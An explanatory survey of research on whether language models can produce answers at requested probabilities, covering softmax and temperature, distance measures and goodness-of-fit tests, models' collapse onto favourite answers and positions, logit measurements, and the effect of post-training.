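# Can language models deliberately control the statistics of their own outputs?

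## What controlling output statistics means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Most tests of these models grade each response separately, by checking whether an answer is correct or whether code runs. That method doesn't work for some instructions. For example, a user can ask a model to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time, and then send the same request two hundred times. Either answer is acceptable each time, so a tester can judge whether the model followed the instruction only by looking at all the responses together.

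Instructions like this have practical uses. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents need the simulated answers to vary as real people's answers do. Teachers who generate multiple-choice tests need the correct answers spread evenly across positions A to D. Randomness also matters when an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) describes a software agent that guards four servers and can inspect only one per request. An attacker who has studied the agent's habits will target the server it inspects least. The agent's best strategy is to pick each server with probability 1/4, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. If it inspects one server only 10% of the time, that rate rises to 90%.

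The target distribution is the set of probabilities that an instruction specifies. The outcome distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each answer to one fixed prompt. A model controls its output statistics if its outcome distribution matches the target distribution and still matches when the target changes.

### From logits to a drawn token

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how a model gets from one token to the next. The model takes all the text so far, runs it through a fixed series of numerical operations, and returns one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of scores. These are the logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns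 them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between logits, so the leading token takes more of the probability. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences and flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for four candidate tokens, whose probabilities come out, in rounded percentages, as follows:

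| Logit of the token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| −1.0 | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Separate software, the decoder, then picks the token. It lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that interval, and chooses the token whose stretch contains the number. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats. Some decoders first discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token.

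Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the decoding step supplies the randomness, so a deterministic model only has to supply the right probabilities. For a choice between two single-token answers, this means producing the right difference between their logits. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of the two softmax probabilities is the exponential of that difference, so a 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same logits would give roughly 84/16 at a temperature of 0.5 and 60/40 at a temperature of 2.

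So a model that is exactly right at one temperature is wrong at every other, unless its logits somehow adjust for the temperature. Users cannot always change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers using Claude, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets the temperature, top-k or top-p to a non-default value.

### From tokens to answers

A model can state the same answer in many ways. Suppose that it replies "Heads" with probability 0.40, "heads" with probability 0.25 and "The coin shows heads" with probability 0.05. The probability that matters for the instruction is the total, 0.70. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write this as a sum. If P(y) is the probability of a complete response y, then the outcome distribution gives answer x the probability

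π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over all responses y that state x.

Some responses, such as refusals or numbers outside the permitted range, give no valid answer. Arabi and colleagues train a model by treating an invalid response as one more outcome, with a target probability of zero. In evaluation, they exclude invalid responses and report how often these occur. This choice can matter when a model often refuses, because a perfect split among the valid answers may then describe only a small share of its responses.

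Long answers complicate things further, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A simple request can therefore require specific probabilities at several steps. Suppose a model must choose uniformly from 1 to 100 and writes numbers digit by digit. Twelve of the numbers begin with 1 (1, 10 to 19, and 100) and eleven begin with each digit from 2 to 9, so the first digit should be "1" with probability 0.12 and each of the others with probability 0.11. After a "1", the model should stop with probability 1/12, write "0" with probability 2/12, and write each of the other nine digits with probability 1/12. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) computes next-token targets this way, by adding up the target probabilities of all answers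 that remain possible after each prefix.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the sum then runs over every possible chain of reasoning. When a model answers immediately, a researcher with access to the logits can compute the outcome distribution directly, without drawing samples. After a stretch of reasoning, the probabilities at the answer are misleading, as Gu and colleagues note, because the reasoning may already have settled on an answer. Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "so I will say heads" in 70% of runs and "so I will say tails" in the other 30%. At the final token, the model would give one answer a probability near 1 in every run, though the outcome distribution is 70/30. Researchers who test reasoning models therefore mostly have to count answers over many runs.

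Controlling output statistics differs from calibration in the more familiar sense, which concerns confidence in factual answers. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. That probability expresses uncertainty about a fact. In the coin request, no answer is correct or incorrect, and the probability is what the user asked for. Baldelli and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. A model could judge its own factual knowledge very well and still fail to produce heads and tails at the requested rates.

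### Independent calls and batch generation

Researchers can collect many answers in two basic ways. With independent calls, they send the same prompt many times, and no call has access to the others. With batch generation, they ask for the whole list in one response. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) used both methods on the same models and distributions. The batch prompt asked for 1,000 samples at once. The prompt for independent calls asked for exactly one random number and nothing else, and was sent 1,000 times.

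The two methods test different abilities. In independent calls, every answer comes from the same outcome distribution, so the model cannot compensate for an earlier excess of heads. Zhao and colleagues split the expected error into a fixed bias, which is the gap between the outcome distribution and the target, and sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of calls N grows.

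In batch generation, each item can depend on the items before it. The model may correct an early imbalance, and may also drift from the target as the list gets longer. Because of this dependence, correct totals are weak evidence that the model chose the items randomly. For example, a list that repeats seven heads and three tails a hundred times matches a 70/30 target exactly, but a reader can predict the rest after the first twenty items. An evaluation of a batch therefore has to check the order of the items as well as the counts.

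Gu and colleagues also use an intermediate arrangement, in which they make separate calls but paste earlier answers into each new prompt. Because each prompt contains the earlier answers, the calls are no longer independent, and for the purposes of control this arrangement belongs with batch generation.

### How far from the target

The usual measure of error is the total variation (TV) distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

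TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation (TV) distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) equivalently defines it as the largest difference, over any set of answers, between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to that set.

A model that always answers "heads" when the target is 70/30 has a TV distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Giving one answer almost every time when the instruction asked for several is called collapse, and its TV distance depends heavily on the target. A fully collapsed model scores 0.8 for an even choice among five options, 0.99 for an even choice from 1 to 100, and 0.01 for a 99/1 coin. A low TV distance can therefore mean that the target was nearly constant.

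Sampling noise is the other trap. Even a perfect 70/30 sampler will rarely give exactly 140 heads in 200 draws. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), about 6.5, which is 0.032 as a share of the 200 draws. With only two possible answers, the TV distance is simply the absolute error in the share of heads. For a roughly bell-shaped quantity, the average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. So the average TV distance of a perfect sampler is

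√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (200π)) ≈ 0.026.

A perfect sampler will miss by more than 0.06 in about one run in twenty, so a count of 146 heads, a distance of 0.03, is no evidence of a fault. It is not much evidence of perfection either, because a sampler whose true rate is 68% or 72% would often produce such counts. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler's average distance falls to about 0.012.

The noise grows quickly with the number of possible answers. A perfect sampler over the numbers 1 to 100, drawn 200 times, has an average TV distance of about 0.27, since some numbers will come up five times and others never. The collapsed coin above has nearly the same score, even though its output never varies. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess TV, which is the measured TV distance minus the average TV distance of a perfect sampler with the same target and number of draws. They estimate that average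 by simulation. An excess TV of 0 means that the model did as well as a perfect sampler would on average, and a lucky run can fall below 0. At 200 draws, the collapsed coin has an excess TV of about 0.27, while the perfect sampler over 1 to 100 averages 0.

The subtraction slightly understates small errors. A coin with a true rate of 68% is 0.02 away from the 70/30 target, but at 200 draws its excess TV averages only about 0.005, because noise and bias partly cancel in some runs. This hardly matters for large failures. Jang and colleagues, who make 200 calls per condition, count a target as failed only when the TV distance exceeds 0.20, which is well above the noise for their short lists of answers. It would matter much more for certifying a model as accurate to within a percentage point or two, which would require thousands of draws.

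Goodness-of-fit tests measure how surprising the sample would be if it came from the target distribution. When the possible answers are discrete, researchers use the chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all answers. With 150 heads and 50 tails against an expected 140 and 60, the sum is 100/140 + 100/60, about 2.4. A perfect sampler would produce a sum at least that large about 12% of the time, so the p-value is 0.12 and the test does not reject the target. With 154 heads, the p-value drops to about 0.03, which Gu and colleagues would count as a failure because their cut-off is 0.05, but which would pass under the 0.01 cut-off that Zhao and colleagues use. For continuous quantities, such as a number drawn from a bell curve, both groups use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the target's.

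A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the size of the sample. The same 68% coin would usually pass at 200 draws and almost always fail at 10,000. Zhao and colleagues chose their stricter cut-off because 1,000 samples can expose minor deviations. A pass means only that the sample was too small to reveal whatever error there is. TV distance better measures how much an error matters, and a test is useful for checking that the error is not noise.

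TV distance also doesn't account for how far apart numerical answers are, so it counts answering 41 instead of 42 as the same error as answering 99. Zhao et al. and Baldelli et al. therefore also report the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move along the number line to turn one distribution into the other.

The software that runs a model also affects its output distribution. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that ran identical copies of a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. The estimated TV distance between the two over whole generated texts was 0.586, but scoring the same texts in batches of a fixed size gave 0.363 or 0.423. The distance grows with the length of the text, so the effect on a one-word answer is probably far smaller. Still, an outcome distribution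 depends on the prompt, settings and serving software as well as the model, so someone who repeats an experiment elsewhere should expect small shifts.

### What "deliberately" means

The word "deliberately" suggests an intention, but intentions can't be inferred from output frequencies alone, so this section uses a behavioural definition. A model deliberately controls its output distribution if a change in the instruction changes the distribution in the right direction and by the right amount. This excludes a model that merely has a habit that matches the target. The definition applies whether or not the model has any inner experience.

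Jang and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first asked for answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, then swapped the two numbers. A model with control would lower its share of A by 0.4. GPT-4o gave A in essentially every call under the original instruction and B in essentially every call after the swap. Its share of A changed in the right direction, but by more than twice as much as it should have. The table compares this pattern with some hypothetical ones.

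| Behaviour | Share of A, target 0.7 | Share of A, target 0.3 | TV distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit, instruction ignored | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 and 0.40 |
| Always the likelier answer (as GPT-4o) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Right direction, too little movement | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Control | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 and 0 |

The model with the fixed habit gets a perfect score on the original target alone. Its average TV distance over both targets is 0.20, which is better than the 0.30 of the model that responds to the instruction but overshoots. Average TV distance cannot distinguish a model that doesn't respond from one that responds by the wrong amount. These faults are different because a model that overshoots has at least identified from the prompt which answer should be more common.

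A model might pass a single swap test because its training happened to cover those numbers. Arabi and colleagues therefore test their trained models on families of distributions that did not appear in training, and Baldelli and colleagues reword the prompt in four ways while keeping the distribution fixed. Success across such changes is much stronger evidence of control than a good score on one coin-flip task.

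Describing a distribution does not count as control either. A model that writes "70% heads, 30% tails" in a single response has processed the request, but it may not produce that split over two hundred separate calls. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe the requested distribution but failed to produce answers that matched it.

### Three routes to a target

A model could produce a requested 70/30 split in quite different ways, and success with one is little evidence that it can use the others.

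The most direct way for a model to control its output statistics is to set the probabilities themselves. If it is told to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" otherwise, it can give "heads" a logit about 0.85 above that of "tails", and sampling then produces roughly that split. This needs no memory of earlier answers and no visible reasoning, so it can work in independent calls. It succeeds only if the model converts the instruction's "70%" into the right difference between the two logits.

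A model can also adjust to earlier outputs in its context. If nine of the first ten coin flips in a list are heads, the model can make tails more likely next. A model whose first answer is badly biased could still reach the right totals this way. But the items then depend on one another, and the method can't work when each call starts without the earlier outputs.

The remaining method is to compute the choice from a seed, a random value that fixed rules turn into an answer. For the coin, a seed between 0 and 1 gives heads if it is below 0.7 and tails otherwise. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt gave a model the seed 0.6394 (to four places) and asked it to choose with equal probability from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that the seed fell in the fifth, which is purple. As a check,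 it multiplied the seed by 7 to get about 4.48 and rounded down to 4, which is purple's position when counting from zero.

This turns a probability problem into arithmetic, which many models are good at, as long as each call gets a new seed. The seed can come from the prompt or from a program that the model runs. If the model has to make up the seed itself, that seed must also be random, and its distribution again depends on the model's own probabilities.

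## Choosing at random in a single answer

In the simplest version of the task, the model must give one answer per call, with no random number in the prompt, no tools and no record of earlier answers. It can then match the target distribution only by giving each answer the right probability.

An informal experiment in early 2024 suggested that models could choose between two answers with roughly the probabilities requested. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they would query the model 100 times independently, and that a certain percentage of the answers, such as 80%, should be A and the rest B. The prompt also supplied the start of the reply, up to the opening bracket before the letter, so that the next token would be the choice. The researchers first counted answers and then read the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. For both models, the probability of A rose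 roughly in line with the requested percentage, along a slightly S-shaped curve, and GPT-4 came closer to the request than GPT-3.5. In a harder variant, the models had to solve a chosen percentage of easy addition problems correctly. Both did worse, GPT-3.5 especially, and the results seemed to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Most later tests suggest the opposite. They used both different models and different prompts, so we can't tell which change explains the different results, but the failures are large and occur in many models.

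### A step where there should be a slope

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 independent calls for each of many values of p. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never answered "1" when p was below 50% and almost always did when p was above it. At p = 45%, it answered "1" in 2% of calls. Seven other models showed the same abrupt switch. Raising Gemini's temperature from 1 to 2, the highest value Google allows for this model, made no real difference.

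The total variation (TV) distance of a step-shaped response equals the smaller of the two requested probabilities, so it is largest for nearly balanced requests and averages 0.25 over all possible requests. Changing the requested probability of an option from 49% to 51% changes how often the model gives that option by almost 100 percentage points.

Models also miss the target when they have to work it out themselves. In one of Yang and Zhang's prompts, a short piece of genetic sequence fits genes A and B equally well. Of the earlier pieces, 1,000 matched A and 1,500 matched B, and the model must assign the new piece so that the final counts reflect the true activity of the two genes. All five models in this test reasoned correctly that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they answered A in close to 0% of calls.

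The rule "always pick the likeliest option" describes models' choices between two options well, but choices among more than two only roughly. Yang and Zhang tested three options, asking for "1" 40% of the time, varying the requested share of "2" from 0% to 60%, and leaving the remainder for "0". When the requested share of "2" was 0%, "0" was the likeliest answer at 60%, and the models gave it nearly every time. When the share of "2" was 10%, "0" was still the likeliest at 50%, but its observed share ranged from 0% to 100% across five models.

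Jang and colleagues tested a wider set of targets in July 2026, with 200 calls for each. Their main model was GPT-4o, an old model by then.

| Requested distribution | What GPT-4o answered |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 in every call |
| A 70%, B 30% | A in every call |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 5 in every call |
| 1 and 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first in 98% of calls |
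| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first in every call |
| 1 to 5 with equal chances | One number in 94% of calls |

In the fourth row, GPT-4o followed only half of the instruction. It never gave a forbidden number, but it never gave a 5 either. In the control condition of the swap test from the previous section, the prompt contained no percentages, and GPT-4o still answered A in all 200 calls. Only its switch to B after the swap therefore shows that it used the percentages.

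Rewording the request hardly helped. Jang and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o how skewed its past answers had been, apologising for unclear instructions, describing the problem in the third person, naming the bias, and showing 20 example answers in the right proportions. The plain prompt averaged a TV distance of 0.52 over five targets, and these versions averaged between 0.47 and 0.52.

They also ran five other models on those five targets, and 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target missed by a TV distance of more than 0.20. Among the exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.055 of a fair coin, which is within the noise of a perfect coin at 200 draws. GPT-5.4 came within 0.13 of a 70/30 target, and Llama 3.3 70B within 0.14. So a newer model can partly match an easy target, but none of the five was reliable across all five targets.

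The most recent test, in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), found the step again. Foster told models to choose between two letters with a stated probability, using nine values from 1% to 99%, and started a new conversation for each decision. The commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Each model made 960 decisions with unequal probabilities. A perfect sampler would pick the less likely letter in about 166 of them, but Haiku and Gemini never picked it, and Luna picked it 6 times.

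Averaged over the nine targets, the error was 16.8 percentage points for Haiku, 18.7 for Luna and 15.5 for Gemini. A model that split the 50/50 case perfectly and otherwise always chose the more likely letter would have an average error of 15.4 points, so this pattern accounts for most of the error in all three. None of the three is its maker's most capable model, and the result may not carry over to the largest models.

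### Favourite answers

When a user asks for equal chances, models tend to pick one option more often than the others. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for uniformly random picks in several formats, again with 200 calls each.

| Request | Commonest answer | Observed share | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
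| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

Only 15 of the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared, whereas 200 fair draws would produce about 87 different ones. The decimals chosen between 0 and 1 ranged only from 0.27 to 0.76. Banning the favourite answer led GPT-4o to favour another. With 42 banned, it chose 37 in 52% of calls, and with 7 banned, it chose 3 in 71%. Its choices of letters were more spread out, and with G banned, the most common was K, at about 16%.

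Models differ in which number they favour and how strongly they favour it. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91% of calls, and Llama 3.3 70B chose 53 in 89%. GPT-5.4's answers varied much more. It produced 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls. Its distribution is still far from uniform, but an observer trying to guess its next answer would usually be wrong.

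Counting answers gives only a rough estimate of how often a model picks the rarer numbers, so *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computed the probability of every number directly, for 18 families of open models. On small ranges, most of the instruction-trained models favoured the same number. Across 33 combinations of model and prompt format, 3 was the most probable number from 1 to 5 in 30 combinations, and 7 was the most probable from 1 to 10 in 28. On larger ranges, no number was the most probable in more than 42% of combinations. The models were more alike in the numbers they avoided than in those they favoured. They almost never returned the first or last number of the range, and from 1 to 100 they hardly ever returned a multiple of 10. In an extreme case, Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability above 0.999 when the range was 1 to 30 and the prompt supplied the opening word of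 the reply.

Gu and colleagues found similar patterns in Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They tested digits from 0 to 9, decimals from 0 to 1, and a bell curve, with 1,024 independent calls for each. For the four models whose p-values they list, the highest was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², far below any usual significance cut-off. On the bell curve, some Qwen answers clustered about half a standard deviation either side of the mean, whereas a correct sampler would put the most answers at the mean.

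Changing the decoder settings didn't help the Qwen models pass the tests. Over a wide range of temperatures, top-p and top-k values, the largest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, for the bell curve at a temperature of 1.8. Above a temperature of 2, the answers still failed, and the models increasingly didn't give a number in the required format.

The models' explanations are also a poor guide to how they made their choices. In one example from Gu and colleagues, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes running an internal random number generator, which supposedly returned 3, but the model's final answer was 8.

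The language of the prompt can also change the result. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 split coin flips 54/46 when the prompt was in Chinese, but its flips were highly skewed in French and Spanish. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 gave varied answers to a random selection request in English but gave the same answer every time in Chinese. A good result in one language is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well when the same prompt is translated.

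### The order of the options

Some of these preferences are for positions in a list. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, and the answers favoured "up", the third item. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the answers favoured "left" and "right", now third and fourth.

They also had Gemini models write a multiple-choice question about probability theory with four options and give the correct answer. The models put the correct answer at C much more often than one time in four. A student could exploit this habit, but it doesn't show a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt never asked for an even spread.

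The server-guarding test from the previous section does show such a failure, because its prompt asked for equal probabilities. An attacker who knew the model's habits would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75% against a guard that chose uniformly at random. The latter two each inspected their least favoured server in about one request in a thousand.

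The order of the options and the words themselves affect a model's choice mainly when the requested probabilities are equal. Yang and Zhang asked models to choose between two words with a 50% probability each, testing 11 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon". Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first. When Yang and Zhang lowered the requested probability of the first word from 50% to 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose that word in any pair, even if it had strongly preferred it at 50%.

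Averaging can also hide a position bias. In Foster's 50/50 condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the letter named in the instruction 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when the prompt listed it second. Foster used both orders equally often, so the two errors nearly cancelled and the average was 51%. A user with one fixed prompt would get one of the two biased rates. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna missed the 50% target even on average, at 63% and 84%.

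### Distributions beyond coins and digits

In many practical uses, the prompt implies a distribution without stating it. In simulated surveys, a researcher describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person might. Jang and colleagues described people to GPT-4o using six traits, such as age, education and political party, and asked opinion questions with five possible answers. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. For 57 of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, although real people who share six traits still disagree.

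Across 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 simulated people had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Randomly shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls added variation that repeated calls had lacked, and reduced the distance to 0.36.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 tasks, in each of which a model must give one sample from a distribution. Some tasks state the distribution and its parameters. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different chances of failure, and the model must give one possible number of failures. In the remaining tasks, the model must give a possible output of a short program that uses randomness, or randomly shuffle a short list. Each model answered every task in 100 independent calls at temperature 1, with reasoning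 switched off in the main runs.

The score, KS@N, is the percentage of tasks the model passes. For each task, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares N of the model's answers with 10,000 samples from the true distribution, and the model passes unless the p-value is below 0.0001. A correct random number generator passes every task, but the cut-off is lenient enough that a model with a modest bias can pass too.

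| Model | KS@1 | KS@10 | KS@20 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 100 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 79.7 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 100 | 54.6 | 16.8 | 3.4 |

The perfect scores in the first column are uninformative because no single answer can fail the test. Even an answer beyond all 10,000 reference samples has an exact p-value of about 0.0002, which is still high enough to pass. Ten answers are also a weak test. If a model always gives the exact median of a continuous distribution, the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the true one is 0.5. With ten answers, that gap gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which passes easily, and the model fails only at around 20 answers.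 The test's weakness with few answers explains how Claude Sonnet 4.6 can pass three quarters of the tasks at ten answers and fewer than one in twenty at a hundred. Each of its answers may be reasonable on its own, so a user who saw only one or two could not notice the problem.

Model size predicts the score poorly. Qwen3.5 2B, which has about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), beat the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family by a wide margin. Rankings also change from task to task. GPT-5.4 was far less collapsed than GPT-4o when Jang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100, but it scored lower on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling tasks, while Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3.5 2B passed about 37%. Nemotron, the overall leader, passed only 3% of the tasks about real-world processes such as network delays and garbage collection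 in software.

Temperature matters more here than for the two-way choices. On the text and code tasks, Nemotron's KS@100 averaged about 5% at a temperature of 0.1 and about 40% at 1.2. A higher temperature can widen a distribution that has roughly the right shape but is too narrow. It does little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

### Switching reasoning on

The main benchmark runs had reasoning off, which might understate what models can do, so Abaskohi and colleagues also tested four open models with reasoning on, using only the text and code tasks. KS@100 rose by 3.5 points for DeepSeek V3.2, to 23.4%, by 2.3 points for Qwen3 32B, by one point for Nemotron, and not at all for Qwen3.5 35B. The reasoning of Qwen3.5 35B did mention a wider range of numbers, but its final answers kept repeating the same one. Numbers taken from the reasoning text passed 47% of tasks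 at KS@20, compared with 17% for the final answers.

Reasoning can make random choices between two options less accurate. Foster ran the same open models with and without reasoning. The average error of Qwen3.8 27B rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points with reasoning, because it then always chose the more likely letter. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, more than twice the correct number, but in only 46 answers after reasoning. Gemma 4 31B always chose the more likely letter in both conditions. Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. When Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B and asked it for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 every time.

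More reasoning doesn't reliably help, perhaps because models use it to justify a particular choice instead of choosing at random. Foster also had models play a game in which the best strategy is to mix two moves unpredictably, and read a random sample of the replies. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the correct mix and then gave reasons for choosing one particular move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

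## Why the probabilities come out wrong

When a model answers A in all 200 calls instead of about 140, the error could come from the probabilities it computes or from the software that draws the token. Researchers with access to the logits can tell which, and in every case they have checked, the probabilities were already wrong before the token was drawn.

### The error in the logits

Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's logits for four of the distributions it had failed to reproduce, and measured the gap between its two most probable answers in nats (natural-logarithm units). A 70/30 choice requires a gap of 0.85 nats. GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, which gives the less likely answer a probability of about one in 2.5 million.

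Asking for B 30% of the time widened the gap between A and B. The gap was 6.50 nats when the prompt contained no percentages, and adding them made B about 3,800 times less likely. This is consistent with the swap test, in which GPT-4o used the percentages only to identify the more common answer.

Smaller models show the same kind of error. For 27 targets with at most 12 possible outcomes, Arabi and colleagues computed the exact outcome distribution of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Its median TV distance from the target was 0.37, none of which came from sampling noise because the distribution was computed exactly. Abaskohi and colleagues found that the logits of Llama 3.2 1B closely matched its sampled answers on two of their benchmark tasks. When the target was U-shaped, neither the logits nor the sampled answers had that shape.

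### What temperature can't repair

Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between logits, but common interfaces cap it at 2, which is too low to correct a large gap. For example, if the logits of two answers differ by 14 nats, a temperature of T reduces the gap to 14/T. A 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85 nats, so T must be about 16.5. At T = 2, the gap is still 7 nats, and the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 calls.

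The same division gives the temperature that each of GPT-4o's measured gaps would need, counting only the two leading answers.

| Requested distribution | Measured gap (nats) | Gap needed (nats) | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 14.75 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 3.75 | 0.51 | 7 |
| 50% and 50%, three other options forbidden | 9.21 | 0 | None is high enough |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | Over 16 | 0.29 | Over 55 |

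Raising the interface's temperature limit wouldn't solve the problem, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary, including the two answers. Suppose that 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 20 below that of the leading answer. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about 0.0002. At a temperature of 17, each is almost a third as likely as the leading answer, and the model gives a valid answer in only about one call in 20,000. This helps explain why the Qwen models in the previous section increasingly failed to return a usable number at high temperatures.

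Changing the temperature can't fix a wrong ranking, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes their order. Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Lowering the temperature pushes that figure towards 1. Raising it brings the figure down towards 0.5 but never below, which is still a hundred times the stated probability.

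With three or more options, adjusting the temperature may not produce the target probabilities even if the model ranks the options correctly. A 50/30/20 target requires a logit gap of 0.51 between the first two options and 0.41 between the last two. Temperature scales both gaps by the same factor, so it can produce this target only if the model's own gaps already have the ratio 0.51 to 0.41.

Arabi and colleagues measured how much adjusting the temperature could help at best. For each of 100 targets, they used the correct answer to choose the temperature that brought the model closest. This removed only 19% of the median excess TV. The best single temperature for all the targets, 2.76, removed 13%. An ordinary user, who doesn't know the model's error in advance, would do worse.

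### The effect of post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, suit human preferences or solve tasks. Jang and colleagues compared base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. As before, a TV distance above 0.20 counts as a failure.

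| Model | Mean TV, base | Mean TV, tuned | Failures, base | Failures, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The base models were unreliable, since all three failed on both uneven five-option targets. Tuning also helped in one case, where the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target and its base model missed by 0.15.

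This comparison is weaker because the prompts differed. Base models often don't follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples and gave the tuned models none. In a second experiment, every model received the same prompt with three examples. To make these models, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights (its trained parameters) from the tuned model's, then added a chosen fraction of the difference back to the base. A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 changes the weights 25% more than tuning did.

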